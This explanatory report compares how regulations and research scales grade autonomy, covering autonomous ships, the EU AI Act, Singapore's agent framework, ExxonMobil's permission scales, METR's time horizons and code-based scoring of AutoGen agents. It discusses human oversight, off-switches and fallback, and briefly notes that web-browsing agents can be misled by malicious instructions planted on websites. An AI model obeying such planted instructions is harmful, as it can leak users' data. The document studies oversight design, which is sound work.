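3. People control the ship remotely, with no crew on board.
4. The ship's own operating system makes decisions and determines actions.

The four degrees mix a person's location with their authority. The step from the second degree to the third moves people off the ship without necessarily taking any decisions away from them. A captain who steers a crewless ship from an office makes the same choices as one who steers from the bridge. A ship at the first degree can even have more decision autonomy than one at the third, since some automated processes on a crewed ship may run unsupervised for a time.

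The IMO adopted its International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in May 2026, and the code took effect on 1 July. It applies to cargo ships and is voluntary for now. The text in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree", without numbered levels. It uses "modes of operation" rather than the four degrees that gCaptain describes it as covering. For each function, the shipowner must record whether it is autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs it, who supervises it and where they are. The modes may change during a voyage.

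A cargo ship might have a crew that handles the mooring ropes in port, software that steers at sea while an officer ashore supervises, and engineers ashore who run the engines. No single degree of autonomy describes this ship well, because it combines a crew, remote control and autonomous decisions. The code would record each of the three functions with its own arrangement. This takes more work to write down, but an inspector could check each entry.

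Fallback has several stages. If one system leaves the conditions it was designed for, but the ship as a whole can still operate within its limits, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If the ship can no longer stay within its limits, it must enter a fallback state that its designers have planned, tested and assessed for risk. If that fails, a contingency plan takes over. Impact affects how many independent safeguards the ship should have, because their number should be proportional to the risk identified in the risk assessment.

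A remotely operated ship makes few decisions in normal use, but it may need considerable autonomy when something goes wrong. Under the code, if a security incident cuts its communications, the ship should enter a suitable fallback state and stay there until people can safely regain control. With no crew on board, it would have to do this alone. A scale that measured only routine human involvement would not capture this autonomy.

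The code also requires a human master, who is responsible for the ship at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may be ashore unless there are people on board. One operations centre may run several ships, but the IMO warns that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of its approval. This is sensible because the same officer would have less attention for each ship.

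*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, discusses a draft of the code and objects that required human oversight seems to conflict with a definition of autonomy as operation without human intervention. The conflict is partly a matter of wording, because software can choose a course without intervention while an officer remains able to override it. But the adopted code also expects crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, so a ship that nobody was ready to take over would not meet the code, even though it would fit the old fourth degree of autonomy.

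### The EU's AI Act names levels but defines none

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses the word "autonomy" for three purposes. The first is to define what the law covers. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is, among other things, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". *Recital 12* describes this as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. Cihon and colleagues treat this wording as an example of decision autonomy.

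The words work as a low threshold, though they suggest a scale. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs a person to type in every input can still qualify if it produces the output by itself and meets the rest of the definition, such as inferring how to generate its outputs. Neither the article nor the recital lists any levels or explains how to tell which of two systems is more autonomous.

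Once the EU's AI Act covers a system, the duties it imposes depend mainly on how the system is used. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, summarises the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including many in hiring, education and credit, and requires transparency for others, such as chatbots. It imposes few duties on most remaining uses.

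A system with little autonomy can therefore face stricter rules than one with a lot. The invoice agent pays bills of up to 5,000 euros on its own, but paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is on the list, even if the recruiter reads every application and makes every decision. This makes sense if the rules are meant to protect people's rights, since a biased ranking can keep someone from getting a job even if the program never acts alone.

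The division of work between person and machine can still affect the class. A system on the high-risk list may be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work or checks a decision that a person has already made. One example in the Act is software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's past marking. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so the program that ranks job applicants would probably remain high-risk.

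The second use of "autonomy" is in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers therefore have to match oversight to a system's level of autonomy, but the law gives no scale for measuring it. Two companies with similar products could in good faith reach different conclusions about how autonomous they are.

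Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, interpret its output and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Someone on the loop could do most of this, and the article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities may be exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

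The third use concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and can consider its number of users, its results on capability tests, its "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

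Here "level of autonomy" describes a model before anyone has decided how to deploy it, and it appears in a criterion about evaluating capabilities, so it is probably best read as what the model could do unaided. In Article 14, the same phrase applies to a system with an intended purpose and people overseeing it. A provider that used one number for both would confuse what the model can do with what the system is allowed to do.

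The duties on high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. The law firm Cuatrecasas announced the law's publication in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), an association of leasing companies.

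### Singapore's guidance for AI agents

Singapore's framework is the only one of the five written specifically for AI agents. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published it in January 2026 and revised it in May. It is voluntary, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026).

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy. For example, an agent that can search and read any file unaided but cannot change anything has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy, while one that can browse the web and modify files but needs approval at each step has a large action-space and little autonomy.

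To assess an agent's risk, a company considers how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Severity depends on the agent's field of use, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether people can reverse its actions. Autonomy is a factor in likelihood, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable. Likelihood also depends on the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems.

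Access to outside systems appears on both lists because it affects the severity and the likelihood of errors in different ways. An agent with web access can do more harm when it errs, such as leaking data or overloading someone else's service. It is also more likely to err, because it can read malicious instructions planted on websites. Closing off the web reduces both the severity and the likelihood of errors.

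IMDA's idea of autonomy has two parts: how much freedom an agent's instructions give it and how much people take part. These can suggest opposite ratings. The invoice agent has little freedom because it follows a simple procedure, but it pays most bills with nobody involved. IMDA's risk table describes autonomy only in terms of freedom, so a company that relied on the table alone could rate the agent as low in autonomy and overlook that nobody approves most of its payments.

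In the framework's advice on oversight, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and gives payments as an example of irreversible ones. It also describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, which is how the invoice agent works. Whether the agent's smaller payments are acceptable without approval would depend largely on whether they can be reversed, and the company can recall a payment only for a short time.

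One of IMDA's case studies shows a company turning such judgements into rules. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

- **Tier 1, 60% of requests:** The agent resolves password resets, access requests and similar matters with the employee who asked. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
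- **Tier 2, 30%:** The agent diagnoses problems such as failed connections between systems and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- **Tier 3, 10%:** The agent does not touch security changes, permission changes or the release of new software.

Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would resolve 600 without an engineer, engineers would approve its work on 300, and people would handle the other 100 themselves. The tiers amount to a scale of permitted autonomy, but Dayos derives them from impact and how feasible oversight is, without first rating autonomy.

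The scheme depends heavily on what counts as reversible. Dayos treats Tier 1 actions as fully reversible, but if the agent wrongly gives someone access to a confidential file, withdrawing the access doesn't make them forget what they read. The reviewer might not find the mistake for two weeks. The question about feasible review is also ambiguous, because if a task happens too fast for people to check, that could be a reason to let the agent proceed or a reason not to use an agent.

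### The five regimes compared

| Regime | What it grades | How impact enters | How oversight and fallback enter | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Nothing by degree; a vehicle passes or fails the self-driving test | Through the standard of safe and legal travel in given places | A user-in-charge must answer a transition demand; the car must cope if they do not | Authorisation, and protection of the user-in-charge from driving offences; not yet in full operation |
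| EASA | Division of authority, Levels 1 to 3 | Separately, through the assurance a system needs | The person's role helps define the level | Guidance and proposed rules |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | No numbered degrees; it describes each function's mode | Through a risk assessment that sets the number of safeguards | A human master is always responsible; the ship needs planned fallback states | Certificates for ships and operations centres; voluntary for now |
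| EU AI Act | Risk by use for systems, mainly capability for models | Through the list of uses and the criteria for systemic risk | People must be able to override high-risk systems and stop them safely | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Risk factors, with no overall score | Through access, scope of action and reversibility | Human approval at important steps, with monitoring and ways to take agents offline | Voluntary guidance |

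## How do scales made for AI agents assign a level?

Singapore's guidance lists what makes an agent risky but doesn't define levels. Researchers have proposed several scales for agents since 2025. Some assign a level based on the user's role. Others give two scores, one for autonomy and one for either the agent's capabilities or what its actions can affect. People sometimes mistake measures of how long a task an AI system can complete for measures of autonomy.

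### The user's role

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show how the levels differ, they imagine one agent doing the same job at each level. The job is to find out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate programs on a computer it shares with its user.

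1. As an *operator*, the user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and offers to complete lines of code.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and they divide the work. The user might leave the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user comments on the plan and advises on which literature to explore. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but can't take over its work directly.
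4. As an *approver*, the user sees the plan but isn't asked for comments. The agent gets in touch only when it is stuck, for example at a login screen, or when it needs a decision signed off.
5. As an *observer*, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The agent does everything else, including finding its own way around obstacles.

Levels 3 and 4 differ partly in the kind of question the agent asks. At Level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the final report, while at Level 4 it proposes a casual, bulleted document and waits for a yes or no.

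The invoice agent fits Level 4 because it asks for approval under a condition set in advance. Suppose it handles 100 bills a month, of which 20 are above 5,000 euros and 2 are above 50,000. Raising the approval limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros would cut approvals from 20 to 2 a month, but the agent would stay at Level 4. The level reflects the kind of involvement a user has and gives little information about how often it occurs.

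### Autonomy as a design choice

All five versions use the same model, tools and computer, so none of these can explain the difference in level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its environment. They sketched the five versions without building them, but the argument holds as long as such versions could be built. That is hard to deny for the lower levels, since a developer can make any agent ask more questions.

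Moving an agent up the scale is harder than moving it down. A developer can stop a weak agent from asking the user questions, but the agent may then produce a bad report or do something worse. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and they think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a case for Level 5 where a user's involvement would make the work worse, or where the agent runs in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world.

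"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer applying for an "autonomy certificate" would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifying body would then run its own private tests. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool that can edit a database would have to apply for a renewal.

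Certificates could make risk assessment less crude. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an AI system's ability to earn money unaided as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can do this with a Level 4 agent that first needs one simple approval. A pass-or-fail test of unaided success would make the Level 4 agent look safer, although the risks are similar if the user readily approves. But certificates would also put the two agents at different levels, so the example counts against treating a certificate as a safety rating.

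To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, a user gives it more help in each round until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines the level. Suppose the required score is 80%. An agent that scores 60% alone, 72% with a user who only approves or rejects its actions, and 85% with a user who also gives advice would be at Level 3. (Feng and colleagues prefer this to inspecting an agent's code, the method of Cihon and colleagues, because code doesn't capture how agent and user interact.)

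This procedure fits poorly with the idea of autonomy as a design choice. If an agent with a better model scored 85% alone, its rating would rise to Level 5, even if the developer had not changed the rules about when it consults people. The test also can't show that an agent will stay within its level. An agent may need advice to do good work but go ahead without it, and a certificate would have to rule that out.

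### Levels for products on the market

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025. To be included, an agent had to reach at least Level 2 and be able to reliably make at least three autonomous tool calls, such as opening a file or sending a message, without step-by-step instructions.

The tool-call test measures capability, as part of a separate requirement that an agent can pursue complex goals. An agent that could make thirty calls alone would pass even if its owner made it ask permission for each one. The Level 2 threshold is also less exact than it looks. Staufer and colleagues explain it with a phrase from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who describe a system that does most tasks independently but relies on a person for "critical determinations". That person's role sounds closer to Feng and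 colleagues' consultant or approver than to a collaborator who shares the work throughout.

The index also has "impact" criteria, but these measure prominence. For instance, an agent could qualify by drawing at least 10,000 online searches or by having a developer worth at least a billion dollars. An obscure company's agent with access to thousands of bank accounts might meet none of these criteria. The index also requires every agent to be able to change things on a computer as well as converse, which is closer to measuring the consequences an agent could have.

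Levels varied by type of product. Chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, the AI tools that helped build them were at Levels 1 to 2, while the finished agents often ran at Levels 3 to 5. Levels also varied within products, where ordinary chat might be at Level 1 and a "deep research" mode anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5. SAE International avoids such ranges by giving each feature of a car its own level, and the same approach would work for AI products.

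Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and, where they could get access, demonstrations. They didn't test how the agents behaved. They found no documented way to stop 4 of the 30 agents. One of the four was HubSpot's Breeze, which they placed at Level 5 when events such as a database change trigger it automatically. Feng and colleagues require an off-switch at Level 5, so either Breeze has one that the public documents don't mention, or its users have less control than Level 5 requires.

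### Permission and capability

Zheng and colleagues object that Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role but gives no way to assess an agent's capability or weigh the consequences of a given level. Their own framework for ExxonMobil has two five-step scales.

| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Perform a single task when a person calls it |
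| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, which people may carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor itself and adapt | Make decisions within set policies, with no human intervention |

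Reviewers first assess the agent's capability level, and its allowed level can't be higher than that. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. An application that is still too risky at level 1, where people have full control, needs a redesign.

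One of the company's systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It consists of several agents, each at capability level 3. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system at level 4 because the agents together can take an instruction to "find and fix data gaps", locate a gap, work out its cause and start a repair. Reviewing each agent separately would have missed this combined ability, which is a good reason to rate complete systems.

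The company allows the system only level 3. A repair job that runs without oversight could corrupt other data or waste computing power, so a supervisor monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The company allows a level as high as 3 because people can check the output against independent records and undo the repairs. The system for reading field reports has neither advantage, and the company allows it only level 2, although its capability level is 3.

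In the data example, the permitted level depends heavily on whether people can undo a repair. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a bad repair could cause "silent data-quality regressions", meaning errors that nobody notices. People can undo such a repair only after they find it, so the level depends on how well they monitor the system as well as on the technical means to restore the data.

Allowed level 3 also covers quite different arrangements. An action qualifies if a person approves it, if people can reverse it, or if there is some other way to limit the damage. The invoice agent's large payments qualify because a person approves them. Its small payments might qualify because the company can recall them, but only for a short time. If nobody checks them within that time, level 4 seems to fit better, because Zheng and colleagues assign it to irreversible actions that nobody approves individually.

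ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaires to answer "Is the risk acceptable?", and Zheng and colleagues advise other organisations to use their own. Two companies could therefore agree on everything an agent can do and still assign it different levels. This is reasonable because the allowed level is a permission, which depends on how much risk a company will accept, but it makes the allowed level a poor basis for comparing products.

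### Who authorises an action and what it reaches

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, also use two scales, designed for regulated settings such as public administration. Their autonomy scale adapts Feng and colleagues' five levels. The other scale grades *agency*, which is what a system can perceive and affect:

1. The agent only reasons about material that people give it.
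2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as creating a draft record.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as submitting a final document or sending a payment.

Feng and colleagues had already separated agency from autonomy, and Singapore's "action-space" is a similar idea. Safin and Balta add the levels and treat reversibility as part of agency. For example, requiring an official to sign off a payment affects the agent's autonomy but not whether the money can be recovered, which depends on the payment itself.

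Rating autonomy and agency on separate scales can show why a system is acceptable. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal page. It has high autonomy, but it can't alter any official record. They also describe a "supertool" that updates databases and sends formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. They consider both workable under strict rules. Systems with high autonomy and high agency are the hardest to deploy, because nobody can catch an error before it takes effect.

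A designer can therefore respond to a risk from an agent by changing either its agency score or its autonomy score. Write staging, for example, lowers an agent's agency from level 5 to level 4 by having it prepare a draft instead of changing the official record. Although the scales are separate, a single change can affect both scores. If the invoice agent drafted its payments and a clerk released them each evening, its agency would fall because it could no longer do anything hard to undo. Its autonomy would fall too, because the clerk would in effect be approving every payment.

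Safin and Balta also consider a public body that uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. An expert could have approved every email, but the designers dropped that step as the sorting became more accurate. The agent now refers a document to an expert only when its confidence falls below a threshold. Safin and Balta assign the agent autonomy level 5 for the documents it handles confidently and level 4 for those it refers.

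They place the emails at agency level 4, as reversible actions, and add that recipients can correct errors. But the reversibility seems to depend largely on a helpful colleague forwarding the email to the right place, although the agency scale is supposed to describe the action and not the people around it. The confidence threshold has the same weakness as Waymo's cars at the construction zones, because an agent that is confident but wrong doesn't ask anyone.

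The agency scale also ignores how much is at stake. It captures how hard an action is to undo, which is an important part of impact, but a payment of 5 euros and one of 5 million euros are both at level 5 if both are hard to undo.

### Why task length can't stand in for autonomy

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

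$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

None of these quantities measures how much people take part when the agent is in use, so a coding agent has the same time horizon whether or not it must ask before acting. METR also says that the horizon isn't the time an agent spends working alone, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

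A long horizon doesn't settle whether people *could* leave an agent alone. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, while the headline horizon is measured at 50%. The horizon also varies greatly by field, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. METR's suite at the time had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person. METR could not say whether an AI system with a three-year horizon would match a human who gets a manager's feedback for three years or one who works entirely alone, and a measure of autonomy would need to distinguish the two.

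METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in a November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The new tasks make the tests a broader measure of capability, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also presents the results that way.

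*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete from start to finish above a set success rate. It grades tasks by complexity rather than by how long people take to complete them, because completion times also reflect differences between the people. That may well improve the grading, but the scale still measures the limit of what an agent can do without help. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, it belongs on the capability scale, where it could inform the ceiling on an agent's permission but not the permission itself.

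### Where impact and fallback come in

| Scheme | Impact | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Not graded, though consequential actions need approval at Level 4 | The agent turns to its user when stuck, except at Level 5 |
| Staufer and colleagues | Not part of the level; entry depends on prominence and the ability to change things | Recorded separately, as documented ways to pause or stop |
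| Zheng and colleagues | Helps decide the allowed level | People can reverse actions at level 3 and handle exceptions at level 4 |
| Safin and Balta | Partly covered by the agency scale, through reversibility | The agent refers hard cases to a person, which lowers its autonomy for that step |
| METR's time horizon | Left out | Left out |

Where these schemes include fallback, it mostly means that a person steps in. J3016 requires a Level 4 car to reach a safe stop by itself, and British law requires a self-driving car to cope if the person doesn't respond. None of the scales for agents requires a comparable ability for a high level. Feng and colleagues list what should happen after someone presses the off-switch as an open question. This matters even for the invoice agent, which might pay the same bill again on restarting if someone had switched it off after it sent a payment but before it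 logged it.

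## How is an agent scored on impact and oversight from its code?

Cihon and colleagues score an agent by reading its source code instead of running it. This avoids the expense of a test run and the risk that an agent able to delete files will delete some during the test. They presented an early version of the method at a workshop of the AI conference NeurIPS in 2024 and published the full account in February 2025.

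The scoring method was tested on AutoGen, a free Microsoft framework for building systems of one or more AI agents. AutoGen handles orchestration, the rules that decide which agent or step runs next and when the run ends. Developers control much of this through settings, such as a single line that determines whether an agent waits for a person before it continues. An inspector can find these lines and grade them using a fixed list. More than 2,300 other projects on the code-sharing site GitHub depended on AutoGen at the time, so the same list could in principle have been used for all of them.

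### Where the five attributes come from

Cihon and colleagues compared regulators' definitions with scales for cars, medical robots and AI to find out what separates one level of autonomy from the next. They found that J3016, the standard for cars, separates levels by the driving tasks the system performs, the operational design domain and the fallback. In their taxonomy, the tasks and the domain correspond to *actions* and *environment*, which make up impact, and the fallback belongs to oversight.

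Simmler and Frischknecht's AI scale grades only oversight. Its upper levels place a person in the loop, then on the loop, then off the loop, and at the top the system acts independently. LangChain, a company with its own agent framework, grades systems by how much the language model decides. Near the bottom of its scale, people write every step. Higher up, the model picks from a list of actions written by people, and at the top it chooses the steps and the list has no limit. LangChain's scale therefore combines what a system can do with how it gets from one step to the next, which Cihon and colleagues grade separately as actions and orchestration.

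The scoring method counts orchestration as oversight, along with *human in the loop* and *observability*. This is debatable, because a fixed sequence of steps gives a developer a kind of control by letting them know in advance what will happen, but it doesn't mean that anybody is watching when the system runs.

### The settings behind the grades

Each attribute has three grades. "Low" always means low autonomy, so a system with an excellent dashboard is low on observability.

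| Attribute | What the inspector looks for | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Conversation only | Prepared tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Protected from changing its host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
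| Orchestration | Limits on rounds or automatic replies | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end |
| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | Always consults the user | Consults the user about ending | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Code for logs or displays | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

To score an agent's actions, the inspector checks whether the developer has switched off code execution. If it is still on, the agent scores high, because it can do anything that software can do. If it is off, the agent scores middle when its instructions tell it to execute functions, and low otherwise. A function here is a prepared tool, such as one that fetches web pages through a particular search engine.

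This rule relies on what AutoGen does when a line is missing. AG2, a project that split off from AutoGen, kept AutoGen's old settings. Its reference page *UserProxyAgent* describes the component that usually runs code, where code execution is on by default. Code execution is off by default in AG2's base class, from which developers build other agents. Omitting the same line can therefore leave code execution on in one part of a program and off in another.

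The environment grade depends on Docker, which runs code in a container, a closed-off workspace that keeps the code from directly changing the rest of the computer. An agent is graded high if the developer has set `use_docker` to false. With Docker on, the grade is middle if the developer has configured a web browser and low otherwise. But code in a Docker container can reach the internet by default, even without AutoGen's browser, so an agent can get the low grade with none of the limits in the definition.

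For orchestration, an agent is graded low if its code sets a limit of one automatic reply or doesn't use these features, middle if it sets a higher limit, and high if it sets no limit. However, AG2's reference gives 100 as the default limit. An agent whose developer sets a limit of 500 replies in a row is therefore graded middle, while one left at the default stops at 100 and is graded high.

The setting for human involvement has three values. With `ALWAYS`, the agent asks for human input at every turn, and the system is scored as low. With `TERMINATE`, the agent asks when the conversation is about to end or when it reaches its limit on automatic replies, and the score is middle. With `NEVER`, the agent doesn't ask at all, and the score is high. A system whose agents have different settings is also scored as middle.

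AG2 demonstrates `TERMINATE` with a game in which one agent guesses a number and another replies "too high" or "too low". The replying agent is limited to one automatic reply, so a person answers every second guess and takes part three times in seven guesses. With a limit of 100, the game would have ended without anyone taking part, but the agent would still have received the middle grade. The low grade doesn't guarantee review either, because under `ALWAYS` the person can skip their turn and let the agent reply.

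The inspector scores observability by searching the code for words such as "log" and "display", since no single setting determines it. A display for users earns the low grade, and logging, tracing or caching earns the middle grade. Caching is an odd inclusion because its purpose is to store a model's answers so that the program doesn't pay for them twice. Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* notes that caching was on by default in the older version, and a stored answer doesn't help a user who is unaware that it exists.

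### GraphRAG and Langflow

Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on a grade for each attribute. Five were the most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, and the other five were ones that Cihon and colleagues considered significant.

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | High | High | Middle | High | Middle |
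| Composio | High | High | Low | High | Low |
| Sibyl System | High | High | Middle | High | Middle |
| Dream Team | High | Middle | Middle | High | Low |
| GraphRAG | Middle | Low | Low | Low | Middle |
| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | High | Middle |
| Letta | High | High | High | High | Low |
| h2oGPT | High | High | Middle | Middle | Low |
| Langflow | High | High | High | High | Low |
| GPT-Academic | High | High | High | Low | Middle |

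GraphRAG, an application for reasoning over a body of data, has the lowest autonomy of the ten on most attributes. The list of settings indicates what its grades imply:

1. **Actions, middle.** The developers switched off code execution but gave the agents prepared tools.
2. **Environment, low.** Docker is on, and there is no configured browser.
3. **Orchestration, low.** The agents send at most one automatic reply, or the program never uses the group features.
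4. **Human in the loop, low.** The agents always consult the user.
5. **Observability, middle.** The program keeps logs but has no display that explains its actions to the user.

The environment grade is somewhat doubtful. `use_docker` determines where AutoGen runs code, but GraphRAG's agents don't run code. They call tools, which normally run in the same program as the agent and outside the container, so the container gives little protection against them.

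The grade for human involvement also conflicts with the paper's description. Cihon and colleagues write that GraphRAG and Dream Team, a software development application, each have one sub-agent that involves a person while the others run without one. Under their rules, this mix should put both in the middle, but the table grades GraphRAG low and Dream Team high.

Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications, is at the other end:

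1. **Actions, high.** Nobody switched off code execution.
2. **Environment, high.** The code runs directly on the host machine, with internet access.
3. **Orchestration, high.** The developers set no limit on the agents' exchanges.
4. **Human in the loop, high.** The agents never consult the user.
5. **Observability, low.** A display lets the user see what the system is doing.

A user of Langflow could therefore watch an agent closely, but the agent would not wait for them. The grades also describe Langflow as a tool for building agents, and its users can presumably build more cautious agents with it. Cihon and colleagues make this point about AutoGen Studio and Composio, and suggest that future work treat such platforms separately from finished applications.

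Cihon and colleagues write that no system scored low on observability, but the table lists five low scores and no high ones. They probably meant that no system had high autonomy on this attribute, because they say the reason for the result is that open-source developers value transparency and therefore keep logs. That would explain why none of the ten systems lacked logs.

The ten profiles invite adding up, but the grades are ordinal, so a total would need a justification that Cihon and colleagues don't offer.

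### How far the raters agreed

Cihon and colleagues report agreement between the three raters as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected if they had assigned the same mix of grades at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. Researchers commonly call anything above about 0.6 "substantial". Kappa was 0.64 overall but varied a good deal by attribute.

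The individual ratings are unpublished, but we can roughly estimate how often the raters agreed from the consensus grades. For actions, eight of the ten applications were graded high and two were graded middle. Two raters assigning grades at random in these proportions would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A kappa of 0.30 then implies actual agreement of 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32, or about 78%.

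| Attribute | Kappa | Estimated chance agreement | Estimated actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

(The same method gives an overall kappa of 0.66, close to the published 0.64, so the estimates are probably not far off.)

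Actions had the lowest kappa of any attribute. They also matter most for impact, because an agent that can run any code can cause almost any harm its environment allows. Cihon and colleagues explain that AutoGen's settings cover only part of what an agent can do. A developer can switch off AutoGen's code execution and still run code through a custom tool or a second framework. The more freedom developers have to add actions, the less a fixed list of settings captures, so the rater has to read unfamiliar code and judge what it permits.

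The estimates suggest another reason. Raters seem to have agreed about actions almost as often as about orchestration, but they would often have agreed about actions by chance because nearly every application was rated high. But with only two applications below the top grade, the test could hardly show whether raters can distinguish applications limited to prepared tools from those that can run anything.

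Observability was difficult to score because raters had to decide whether a log helped only the developer or also made the user aware of what was happening. Environment was also difficult, because an agent in a container might still reach other systems through their APIs.

The overall kappa is also higher than the average of the five attributes' separate kappas, which is 0.54. Pooling the attributes gives raters credit for knowing that actions usually score high and observability never does, which they could know without reading the code. The separate kappas are more informative for anyone who wants to use the profile.

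### What the code leaves out

Cihon and colleagues' full taxonomy also includes an agent's goals, its interactions with other agents, and its fallback when something fails. They left these unscored because each depends on the model or on how the system is deployed. For example, a user may not enter the goal until the agent starts. Orchestration settings limit how long agents may talk to each other, but not what they may agree to do. Fallback seems the easiest to infer from code, since programmers often specify what should happen after an error, though only a failure would show whether it works.

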